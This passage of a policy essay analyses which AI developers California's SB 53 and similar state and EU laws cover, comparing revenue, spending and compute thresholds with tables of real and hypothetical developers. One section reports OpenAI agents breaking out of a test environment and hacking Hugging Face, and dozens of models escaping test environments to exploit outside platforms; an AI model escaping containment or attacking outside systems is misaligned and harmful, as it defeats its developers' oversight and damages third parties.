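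Only the legislature can act on that advice. In the EU, the Commission can change the compute threshold by delegated act, without a new law. Arnold and Bernardo called updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy and warned that legislators would probably leave it out unless someone championed it. California took a year to replace SB 1047, which 165 companies and organisations had formally opposed. A bill imposing heavier duties on start-ups could face similar resistance.

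*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, still treats the choice of which companies to cover as an open question for California. It also urges the state to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Without earlier warnings from small developers, legislators might not learn that they need to extend the law until after a disaster. Newsom had rejected waiting that long in the veto message, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe".

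## The case for using a company's AI spending instead of its revenue

A laboratory that has raised $3 billion and sold nothing is small by revenue but very large by spending. A spending test could cover it while it is still building its first model, but California's heavier duties, which depend on revenue, would not. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest argument for such a test. Dean Ball is a policy analyst who later worked at the White House and then at OpenAI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan is a legal scholar.

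They would replace both the compute threshold and the revenue test with entity-based regulation, their term for applying the law to companies based on their characteristics. They also reject regulating frontier AI mainly by its uses, because such rules reach far more people. They argue that under a 2025 Texas bill on automated decisions, a small firm that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment for the site's algorithm.

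### The argument against compute thresholds

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering. It beat other leading models at mathematics and programming, and did better when given more computing time per answer. A law that counts only training compute ignores that extra computing. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a far smaller model that outperformed many leading models in both subjects. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. Within months its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding.

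Developers can also run dozens or hundreds of small models together on one task. Each may be well below a compute threshold, but Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume the group is safer than one large model.

Their second complaint is that nobody agrees on what counts as training. By early 2025 industry observers estimated that 10 to 20 percent of a model's compute went on training after the main run. A legislature that uses a compute threshold has to settle questions such as these:

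- Does the compute used to generate synthetic training data count?
- If a run crashes and the developer restarts it from an earlier save, does the lost work count?
- If a model keeps learning after release, does all the compute used to run it become training compute?
- If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold, does the law cover the new model?

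Lawmakers have answered some of these questions. California's count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes, and the EU counts synthetic data even if the developer discards it. But different answers can put the same model above the threshold in one jurisdiction and below it in another. These differences also give developers a reason to arrange their training to stay under the threshold, and regulators a reason to audit that training.

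The case against compute thresholds has grown stronger since 2025 because newer models are more efficient. Suppose a laboratory spends $5 billion a year on AI research but has never used more than 8 × 10^25 operations on one model. It has no duties as a frontier developer in California, New York or Illinois, whatever its revenue, even if its models are the best in the world. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, so 8 × 10^25 is a realistic figure for a leading model.

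Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some dangers do not come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a training method, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly disband the committee responsible for preventing both. This argument is mainly about what duties a law should contain. SB 53 already requires large developers to explain how they protect model weights and manage internal use, although it identifies those developers partly by compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that it could be a sensible intermediate step for a law to use a compute threshold to decide which companies it covers, but regulate the whole company.

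### A trigger of $1 billion a year

The sample text covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered research means work intended to produce broadly capable models that learn from large and varied datasets. A bank that spends heavily on fraud-detection software would fall outside the definition.

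The words about planned spending matter most for newcomers. If the laboratory with $3 billion budgeted $1.2 billion for its first year, it would be covered that year, two years before SB 53's heavier duties applied to it. A laboratory that budgeted $950 million but spent $1.1 billion would not be covered until its second year.

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the figure only as an illustration. They suggest that a law could count only spending on compute, accept either of two spending measures, or combine spending with a compute threshold. They also expect legislators to adjust a spending figure less often than a compute figure, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the models do. In mid-2025 they estimated that five to ten American companies were at the frontier.

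A company could spend less than $1 billion on AI, and so not be covered, and still train a very large model. At the B200 prices used earlier, $900 million would buy nearly 10^27 operations, or almost ten times California's compute threshold, though the company would also have to pay its researchers. As chips get cheaper, companies will be able to train larger models without being covered, as they would have under SB 1047's cost test. Inflation lowers the real value of the $1 billion limit, but much more slowly than chip prices have fallen.

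### The four developers under each test

To compare the tests on the four invented developers, suppose that A spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research, B spends $1.2 billion of its investors' money, C spends $150 million and D spends $400 million. The table leaves out the compute threshold at first.

| Developer | Annual revenue | AI research spending | Revenue above $500 million | Spending above $1 billion | Either one |
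|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 billion | $1.5 billion | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| B | $50 million | $1.2 billion | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| C | $2 billion | $150 million | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| D | $50 million | $400 million | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The spending test corrects both of the revenue test's mistakes in this example. It covers B, which is building powerful models with investors' money, and leaves out C, whose revenue comes from something else. The either-or test covers both B and C. Adding a threshold of 10^26 operations to the either-or test would exclude C while still covering A and B.

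None of the three tests covers D, although it has used as much training compute as A. A lower spending threshold of $100 million in training costs would have covered D, because training its model cost about $185 million on B200 chips.

A spending test also has a weakness that a revenue test does not. Suppose B finishes its model, dismisses half its researchers and cuts its budget to $300 million a year. After a year it would no longer be covered, even though millions of people might still be using the model and B's revenue would probably be rising. There is a good reason to accept either test, because spending is the better sign that a company is developing something new and revenue is the better sign that customers are using what it has already built.

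### Anthropic's spending alternative

Anthropic published its transparency proposal, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, on July 7, 2025, the same day as Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper. California's committee took its revenue figure from the proposal, which also included a spending figure. As examples of possible thresholds, Anthropic gave annual revenue "on the order of $100 million" or research or capital expenditure on the order of $1 billion a year. Capital expenditure would include buying chips and building data centres.

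Anthropic did not make clear whether a company had to exceed only one of these figures or whether legislators should choose between them. It presented both as ideas it had discussed internally, asked start-ups for their views, and recommended reviewing the figures periodically.

The California State Assembly's committee adopted only the revenue figure because it wanted to spare smaller start-ups. A test based on either revenue or spending would have served that purpose less well, because it would have covered start-ups with very large budgets. Neither the committee nor Senator Wiener appears to have explained publicly why they left spending out. The omission was odd because supporters of the bill had described its targets by their spending. An analysis from the California Legislature referred to companies "spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train the most advanced AI models".

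New York gave up its own spending test to match California, which says little about which test works better.

The framework that Anthropic (2026) published a year later removed the ambiguity by covering companies that meet its compute threshold and a threshold for either AI revenue or research spending. With the budgets above, it would cover A and B. Anthropic would adjust the revenue figure for inflation, which none of the three states does, and have a government agency review the criteria at least once a year.

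Counting only AI revenue excludes most retailers and banks, but a company must then decide how much of its income comes from AI. A search company that uses AI to rank results and place advertisements could justify very different figures.

### Could a company hide its spending?

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some developers to try accounting tricks, such as spreading research costs among several companies so that none exceeds $1 billion. They reply that courts and regulators already know how to deal with this. Judges sometimes hold owners responsible for the debts of a company they used as a front. Labour law can treat several closely connected businesses as one employer, and banking rules can depend on who controls a company. SB 53 similarly adds up the revenue of affiliates. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think evasion would be easy to spot, because so few companies can credibly claim to be at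 the frontier.

This is a good answer to attempts to split up a company, at least for the largest laboratories, which are clearly not small businesses. It is less helpful for a company that spends close to $1 billion and has honest doubts about which costs count. A cloud company may use the same chips to train models and serve customers, and its engineers may divide their time between a new model and an old product. American public companies report their total research and development costs, but accounting rules do not require them to report the share for general-purpose AI separately.

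A spending test avoids some of the disputes over compute. Crashed runs, failed experiments and synthetic data all cost money, so they all count. The test would replace technical questions with accounting questions, which auditors have more experience answering.

### Dangerous models behind the frontier

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider underinclusion a more serious objection than evasion. If dangerous capabilities became cheap, a company spending far less than $1 billion might build a model that helped many people make biological weapons. They reply that the law would still need to cover the leading companies, whose models could pose new dangers, such as sophisticated deception during training, or make existing dangers worse.

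That reply shows why a company test would remain useful, but it does not deal with the cheaper model. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for risky systems behind the frontier. They consider three options. A second set of company rules might work if only a manageable number of smaller developers had the dangerous capability, but they doubt that this would last. Strict limits on owning and using powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They are most confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models for defence.

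Switching from revenue to AI spending would help with companies like B, which are small only by sales, but not with a company that is small by every measure and has built something dangerous. The findings in *California SB 53* (2025) leave that case to future laws.

### The comparison with banking

American financial law often sets a company's duties by its size. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this suits businesses whose products change quickly and whose safety depends on the company's day-to-day conduct. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight, whereas a manufacturer usually cannot make a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory. They consider an AI company more like a bank, because attackers keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards and the developer has to keep responding.

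Banking is also a warning about where to set the threshold. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold above which banks automatically faced stricter federal supervision, from $50 billion to $250 billion. It allowed the Federal Reserve to apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion, but in 2019 the Fed chose lighter rules for most of them. California later raised its draft revenue threshold by the same factor of five.

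Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Customers withdrew $42 billion on March 9, 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

The Federal Reserve's own review, led by Vice Chair Michael Barr and published that April, listed the bank's managers first among the causes of its collapse. It also found that supervisors had been slow to recognise the bank's weaknesses and make it fix them, and that the lighter rules, together with a shift in supervisory policy, had impeded effective supervision. The Fed's staff estimated that under the old liquidity rules the bank would have been about 9 percent short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and about 17 percent short in February 2023, so the old rules would have exposed a problem several months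 before the collapse. The review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, focused on the bank's risky strategy and the supervisors' failure to act on what they knew.

The higher threshold was thus a contributing cause, but perhaps not the main one. Supervisors had the power to act against the bank but used it too late, so a lower threshold would not have guaranteed a rescue.

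The bank's growth is a closer parallel to AI. Its assets roughly tripled between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, but its first supervisory stress test was not due until 2024. A successful AI laboratory can grow even faster, and a test based on last year's figures will always be late. Ball and Ramakrishnan reduce the delay by including planned spending.

The comparison with banks favours wider coverage of AI companies in two respects. First, every insured American bank has a government supervisor, whatever its size, and the 2018 dispute was over how strict that supervision should be. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text, a developer below $1 billion would have no duties. Second, a bank's assets roughly indicate how much damage its failure can do, but a weapon designed with the help of a small company's model could kill as many people as one designed with the help of a large company's.

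Ball and Ramakrishnan make a better case for considering company size when they discuss AI systems with hundreds of millions of users. An attack on such a system could disrupt businesses throughout the economy even if the model could not design a weapon. However, that danger depends on how many people rely on the system. Research spending is a poor measure of that, and revenue or user numbers would be better.

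### Other replacements for the revenue test

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, proposed a different spending test in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* in August 2026. The test would cover a developer that had trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and had spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. It would cover A, B and D if they bought their training at B200 prices and paid for it within the year. If D had trained in 8-bit arithmetic, its run would have cost about $93 million, and the test would not have covered it unless it had also spent about $7 million on other models.

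ARI also borrowed from banking. Its plan would give each covered developer a standing government oversight team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. ARI limits the plan to "a handful of well-resourced frontier developers" because it considers the most salient risks concentrated there. But the number of such developers could grow quickly. Epoch AI expects roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

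That forecast is one reason the Center for Data Innovation wants a capability-based definition, which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would write with industry's help. The think tank also points out that developers can shrink a large model while keeping much of its behaviour, so two equally capable models may fall under different rules. A capability-based definition would cover a dangerous model from D whatever D earned or spent.

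Ball and Ramakrishnan had already explained why it is difficult to base a law's coverage on dangerous capabilities. Researchers disagree about how to measure these capabilities, and some may emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. One purpose of the law is to find out which models are dangerous, so a law that applies only to models already known to be dangerous starts too late. It could also discourage companies from testing their models, since a bad result would bring them under the law.

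Government testing would weaken that incentive, but CAISI would need access to models from companies that the law did not yet cover. A compute or spending test could identify those companies first. ARI and Anthropic both suggest a similar sequence. ARI would start with compute and spending, have the regulator review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle, and adopt a capability definition once CAISI has helped produce a workable one. Anthropic thinks a capability threshold may make sense as the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls. Ball and Ramakrishnan are also open to extra duties for any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities, though they urge caution.

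In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, on which Ball served as an adviser, considered which companies a law should cover in terms of the evidence the law produces. It presents SB 53 as a way to avoid both acting too early, which may entrench bad rules, and waiting too long, which may leave society exposed. Companies disclose how they manage risk, the government checks their claims, and legislators use the results to write better laws. The report lists the choice of companies among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. On this view, exempting B has a drawback even if B never causes an accident, because the state learns nothing about how a heavily funded newcomer tests its models.

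On November 18 Governor Newsom released recommendations under which California would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). B and D would have much heavier duties than they do now. Taken literally, "all AI companies" would also include C and thousands of firms that have never trained a large model, so a bill would still need to define the term. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor will decide whether to sign such a bill.

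## Which developers the thresholds catch and miss

To place a company in one of SB 53's tiers, an outsider needs to know its revenue for the preceding calendar year, including that of its affiliates, and the compute used to train its largest model. In December 2026, the relevant year is 2025. Revenue is usually easier to estimate, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish the training compute of individual models.

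No company is publicly known to have used more than 10^26 operations on a model and earned $500 million or less, so nobody can name a developer that the revenue test now exempts from the heavier duties. The compute threshold matters more at present, since most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 are below it.

### Fifteen developers

When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training text, anyone can estimate the compute of the main training run. The usual formula multiplies three numbers: six, the parameters that the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word), and the number of tokens. The six stands for two operations per parameter when the model processes a token and four more when the developer works out how to adjust it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens:

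- 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, so it underestimates compute. It supplies the table's compute figures for DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory. Meta published its own figure, and Epoch AI estimated Mistral's. Revenue figures for listed companies come from their accounts.

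| Developer | Revenue or funding | Public compute figure | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Above $20 billion a year, annualised, end of 2025 (its finance chief) | None | Heavier duties, almost certainly | Systemic-risk, almost certainly |
| Anthropic | Above $5 billion, annualised, August 2025 (company) | Most 2026 models below 10^26 (Kaplan) | Heavier duties | Systemic-risk, almost certainly |
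| Google | Above $400 billion, 2025 (Alphabet) | None for current models | Heavier duties, almost certainly | Systemic-risk, almost certainly |
| xAI | About $15.5 billion, 2025 (Elon Musk's forecast for SpaceX, now its parent) | Grok 3, February 2025: above 10^26 (Center for Data Innovation) | Heavier duties | Systemic-risk |
| Meta | $201 billion, 2025 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024: 3.8 × 10^25 | Probably heavier duties | Systemic-risk |
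| Microsoft | $282 billion, year to June 2025 | MAI-1-preview, August 2025: number of chips only | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nvidia | $216 billion, year to January 2026 | Nemotron-4 340B, June 2024: 1.8 × 10^25 | Unknown | Systemic-risk |
| Alibaba | $137 billion, year to March 2025 | Qwen3-235B, April 2025: 4.8 × 10^24 | Unknown | Ordinary on this figure |
| Mistral | Above $400 million, annualised, February 2026 (Financial Times) | Mistral Large 2, July 2024: 2.1 × 10^25 | No known duties | Systemic-risk |
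| Safe Superintelligence | No known revenue; $3 billion raised by April 2025 | None | Unknown | None before it markets a model |
| Thinking Machines | Revenue unknown; $2 billion raised in July 2025 | None | Unknown | Unknown |
| Reflection AI | Revenue unknown; $2 billion raised in October 2025 | None | Unknown | Unknown |
| DeepSeek | Unknown | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024: 3.3 × 10^24 | No known duties | Ordinary on this figure |
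| Moonshot | Unknown | Kimi K2, July 2025: 3.0 × 10^24 | No known duties | Ordinary on this figure |
| Allen Institute for AI | Nonprofit; 2025 income unknown | OLMo 2 32B, March 2025: 1.2 × 10^24 | No known duties | Ordinary, with open-source relief |

Several of these models are old, and their developers have probably used more compute since. The systemic-risk entries are based on the EU's presumption, which a developer can contest. For models on the EU market before August 2025, such as Mistral Large 2, the duties start only in August 2027.

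Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Alibaba all earn hundreds of times the revenue threshold, or close to that, so their status under California's law depends entirely on compute. Microsoft has said it trained MAI-1-preview on about 15,000 H100 chips, but not for how long. At the rate used earlier, those chips perform 6 × 10^18 useful operations a second, and would reach the EU's compute threshold after 19 days and California's after 193.

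Alibaba has disclosed that Qwen3-Max, a larger model than the one in the table, has more than 1 trillion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, but not how many parameters it uses for each token. The model exceeds the European threshold of 10^25 operations if that number is above 46 billion, and the American threshold of 10^26 if it is above 460 billion. The three Chinese models in the table each use less than a tenth of their parameters for each token, so Qwen3-Max could easily be above the European threshold but is very unlikely to be above the American one.

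SB 53 defines a frontier developer as any "person" who has trained a sufficiently large model, wherever that person is, so a French or Chinese company could qualify. But if the company had no office or assets in the United States, the attorney general would have to establish that California law applied to it, and would then struggle to collect a penalty.

### Counting the lower tier

No developer is known to be in SB 53's lower tier. Seven of the fifteen developers have, or may have, revenue of $500 million or less, but none of them has disclosed a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

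The Allen Institute publishes its training data and methods, so it can be ruled out with some confidence. The threshold is about 5 times the public figure for Mistral, 30 times the figure for DeepSeek and 33 times the figure for Moonshot. Those figures are at least a year old, and Mistral in particular could have crossed the threshold since.

Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI are the most likely candidates. A run of 10^26 operations on B200 chips costs $93 million. Safe Superintelligence had raised enough by April 2025 to pay for 32 such runs, and either of the other two could have paid for 21. They also have to pay researchers and run experiments, but they clearly had enough to cross the threshold once. It is not publicly known whether any of them has done so.

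A lower-tier company could easily go unnoticed. Smaller frontier developers must publish a short report, but it does not have to give the model's training compute or the company's tier. A developer that has released nothing does not have to publish the report at all. New York's register will not help either, because it is for large frontier developers and smaller ones do not have to join.

The rule on affiliates puts some companies in the heavier tier that might otherwise have qualified for lighter duties. According to the Center for Data Innovation, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model above the compute threshold. xAI is in the heavier tier even if few people pay for Grok, because SpaceX's income from rockets and satellites also counts. DeepSeek could also fall into that tier if it crossed the compute threshold, because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls a hedge fund, High-Flyer, whose fees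 would count towards the $500 million revenue threshold.

An empty lower tier weakens both sides of the argument about Developer B, because the start-up that would have to spend a tenth of its revenue on compliance and the start-up whose dangerous model escapes the heavier duties are both still hypothetical. For now, the revenue test is meant to protect companies that may exist in a few years. But a start-up with a dangerous model may already exist without outsiders knowing, since they can learn very little about a well-funded laboratory with no product.

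### What SB 53 requires for a Claude model below 10^26

According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan attributed the low training compute of most 2026 Claude models to rapid algorithmic progress and argued that compute is no longer an adequate measure of what a model can do. backslashN also quotes the disclosure as saying that in many cases the models used "considerably less".

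Anthropic is still a large frontier developer. A company meets the compute threshold if it has trained, or begun to train, even one model above 10^26 operations. Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, guessed that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, are above the threshold. He thought Opus 5.5 was probably above it too and Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below it. These are an outsider's estimates, but they fit Kaplan's word "most".

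In the text of SB 53 reproduced by AGORA, most duties concern frontier models. A smaller Claude model is not a frontier model, so Anthropic's status as a company only partly determines which duties apply.

| Duty | Does it reach a Claude model below 10^26? | Does Anthropic have it anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No, the framework has to apply only to frontier models | Yes |
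| Publish a report on release | No, not even the seven basic facts | Only for its frontier models |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Only for its frontier models |
| Report critical safety incidents | No, the Act only encourages it | Only for its frontier models |
| Avoid false statements about catastrophic risk | Only if the statement also concerns the company's frontier models or general risk management | Yes |
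| Protect whistleblowers and run an anonymous channel | Yes, for any foundation model | Yes |

As a result, SB 53 can require more for a weaker model than for a better one. If Developer B releases a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, it must publish seven facts about the model and report any critical safety incident. If Anthropic releases a better model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, SB 53 requires neither. Anthropic publishes long safety reports on its models anyway, but it could stop doing so for models like this one without breaking SB 53.

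The whistleblower rules, which also cover a frontier developer's smaller models, define a critical safety incident more broadly than the reporting rules do. They include theft of model weights that leads only to property damage, while the reporting rules count such theft only if it leads to death or injury.

Anthropic might also expose its smaller models to the penalty by covering them in its framework, because a large frontier developer can be fined if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". If a company's framework promises tests for every model it releases, and the company skips them for a model below the threshold, the attorney general could argue that it has broken the framework. The company could answer that the Act requires a framework only for frontier models and that any other commitments are voluntary. The wording supports either reading, so a cautious company might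 promise less.

The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, ten times lower than 10^26, so a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would be presumed to pose systemic risk there, and its developer would have to complete the full set of evaluations and incident reports. The remark that many models used "considerably less" than 10^26 does not establish how many are also below 10^25.

### Adding up a model's compute

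Kaplan's figure and the law's may not measure the same thing. Both include training after the main run, but they may differ for a model that starts from an earlier one. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later material modification that the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". Suppose a laboratory builds three versions in sequence:

- The first takes 7 × 10^25 operations.
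- For the second, the laboratory adds 2 × 10^25 to the same weights. The legal total is 9 × 10^25.
- For the third, it adds another 2 × 10^25. The legal total is 1.1 × 10^26, so this version is a frontier model.

A company that counted only the new training compute would report 2 × 10^25 operations for the third version and wrongly conclude that it was far below the threshold. Nesov suspects that both Anthropic and OpenAI build some versions this way. If so, a few Claude models that look exempt might not be, depending on how Anthropic counted their compute.

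People who follow the industry closely have misjudged how much compute leading models use. Four days before Kaplan's disclosure, David Sacks attacked a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs as about a hundred times below the leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27 (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). His estimate is more than ten times the compute of most Claude models released in 2026. It may be closer for the very largest models, though Nesov guesses only 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5.0.

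Large companies can also have small training runs. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on chips and data centres between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A training run that reached California's threshold would cost $93 million, less than 1 percent of that quarter's spending. The rest pays for serving customers, experiments and other uses of chips, which count towards the threshold only if they go into training a particular model.

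The gap will probably widen. Nesov estimates that training methods introduced in 2026 make each operation about three times as effective as before. If so, a laboratory could now match Fable 5.0 with 10^26 operations. SB 53 would not cover that model, because it applies only to models trained with more than 10^26. Another threefold improvement would reduce the number of operations needed to about 3.3 × 10^25.

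### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI is clearly a large frontier developer, but California said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

A break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage counts as a critical safety incident only if the model deceived its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. This is difficult to establish from a break-in alone.

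California would have received no report even if it had put every company in the table into the heavier tier, because smaller frontier developers report incidents under the same definition. Senator Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047. OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53 afterwards, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

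EU law did better with the break-in. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that it was reportable under the AI Act, but warns that future ones may not be. In November the Governor of California proposed expanding incident reporting, citing dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. For a state that wants early warning, redefining an incident looks more urgent than changing the revenue threshold.

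### The most capable models outside the heavier duties

Anthropic's smaller models are the strongest known models to which SB 53's heavier duties do not apply. According to Kaplan, some of them advanced the frontier in 2026. They are exempt only because they fall below the compute threshold, since Anthropic is in California and its revenue is far above $500 million.

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is the best-documented case among models from companies outside the heavier tier. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranked it first among open-weight models on an index of cyber capability, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Hacking is one of the dangers SB 53 names, so this index is more relevant to the law than a general benchmark would be.

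On the available figures, Z.ai would fall below both of California's thresholds. GLM-5, an earlier version of GLM-5.3, used 40 billion parameters per token and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 6.8 × 10^24 operations. GLM-5.3 would have needed about fifteen times as much computation to count as a frontier model. Z.ai's prospectus for its Hong Kong listing reported 2024 revenue of 312 million yuan, or about $43 million, which would have had to grow more than elevenfold in 2025 to pass $500 million. Even if Z.ai had passed both thresholds, California would have had to enforce its law against a company in Beijing.

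| Models | Evidence of capability | Why the heavier duties do not apply | Effect of abolishing the revenue test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models below 10^26 | Some advanced the frontier in 2026 | Compute | None |
| GLM-5.3 | First among open-weight models in cyber capability, October 2026 | Compute, and probably revenue; enforcement would be difficult | None |
| Any unreleased models at Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines or Reflection AI | None published | Unknown; revenue, if a model is above 10^26 | Heavier duties, if a model is above 10^26 |

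Lowering California's threshold to 10^25 operations would probably cover most of the exempt Claude models, but a model of GLM-5's size would still fall below it. The EU's threshold also misses models of that size, but the Commission can designate them individually.

Anthropic's figures also show why capability does not always track training compute. Radar Digital reports scores on the company's internal capability index, which combines many tests. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140, although they were almost equally good at predicting text after their main training runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 did at the same stage, but scored 137 against o3's 149. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, but a good method can add much more capability per operation than a longer main run.

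These scores need some caution because the two companies measure text prediction on different data, and Anthropic ran the capability tests under varying conditions. The index also measures general ability, and a model can be good at mathematics without being much use to someone building a weapon. The evidence is good enough to show that compute is a poor way to rank models, but not which model is the most dangerous.

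### What developers would have to disclose

Knowing two facts about each company would settle most of the unknown entries in the large table: whether it has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations as the statute counts them, and whether it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. A company could answer yes or no to both without revealing its exact compute or its accounts, and a state could ask every developer above, say, 10^25 operations for these answers each year.

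Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every job that runs on their chips, including the chip-hours, the purpose and the model involved. The log is meant to verify a slowdown in AI research, but an auditor could also use it to check a model's training compute by adding up the entries for that model and its predecessors. A model trained on B200 chips would reach California's threshold at about 31 million chip-hours.

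Dean and Larsen think a basic version of the log would be too easy to cheat, for instance by labelling research as something else. They expect stronger auditing to keep the error to about 6 percent, even if companies try hard to mislead. If the same margin applied to a single model's total, it would be unclear whether the model crossed the 10^26 threshold only if its total were between roughly 9.4 × 10^25 and 1.06 × 10^26 operations.

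Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish how it divides its compute among different uses, and that evaluators from several outside organisations work inside Anthropic to check the numbers. This would show how much compute goes into developing new models in total, but not whether any one model crossed 10^26 operations, so a regulator would still need the figure for each model.

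Capability is harder to compare because companies choose their own tests, and a laboratory with no product may publish no results. A useful comparison would run the same tests of hacking, weapons assistance and resistance to human control on models from every tier, including unreleased ones, with and without their safeguards. Without that comparison, California can't tell whether its 10^26 threshold separates more dangerous models from less dangerous ones or mainly separates older training methods from newer ones.

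## Whether a company can stay below the revenue line, and for how long

A frontier developer can avoid the heavier tier by arranging its ownership so that a richer company's revenue does not count as its own, or by keeping its own revenue at $500 million or less. The three state laws address the first method fairly well but barely address the second. A company may also stay in the lower tier for a year or more without trying to, because the laws use revenue from the previous calendar year and an AI company's revenue can grow several times over in that time.

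### What makes two companies affiliates

California, New York and Illinois all add the revenue of a developer's affiliates to the developer's own. An affiliate is a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or through intermediaries. Affiliates therefore include a parent company, even one that controls the developer through a chain of holding companies, and any sister company with the same controlling owner.

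None of the laws defines control. Their wording nearly matches that of a federal securities rule, which defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies through votes, contracts or other means. A state court could use that definition but doesn't have to.

Even under the federal rule, companies differ on who counts as an affiliate. Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, notes that companies typically include anyone who owns at least 10 percent of the shares, though some use 5 percent. A large minority investor's revenue would often count if state courts followed that practice, but rarely if they required a majority of the votes. The California Legislature told courts to construe SB 53 "liberally" to achieve its purposes, which favours the wider reading.

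### Three ownership structures

Each laboratory in the table has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

| Structure | Laboratory's revenue | Other company's revenue | Revenue that counts | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spin-out; the parent keeps 80% of the votes | $60 million | $5 billion | $5.06 billion | Heavier |
| Spin-out; the parent gives all its shares to its own scattered shareholders | $60 million | $5 billion | $60 million | Lighter |
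| Cloud provider has 30% of the votes and one of seven board seats | $200 million | $100 billion | Probably $200 million | Probably lighter |
| Cloud provider has 30% of the votes and appoints four of seven directors | $200 million | $100 billion | $100.2 billion | Heavier |
| Hedge fund manager owns the laboratory; good year | $40 million | $600 million | $640 million | Heavier |
| Hedge fund manager owns the laboratory; poor year | $40 million | $300 million | $340 million | Lighter |

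A spin-out helps only if the parent gives up control. Even then, if one person has most of the votes in the parent, that person will also have most of the votes in the laboratory after the shares change hands, so the two companies will still be affiliates.

The laws also leave unclear when a split begins to count for the revenue test. If the companies separate on July 1, 2027, the laboratory could argue that it has no affiliates from that day. The attorney general could reply that the test concerns revenue in 2026, when the parent was still an affiliate. On that reading, the laboratory would keep the heavier duties until at least the end of 2027.

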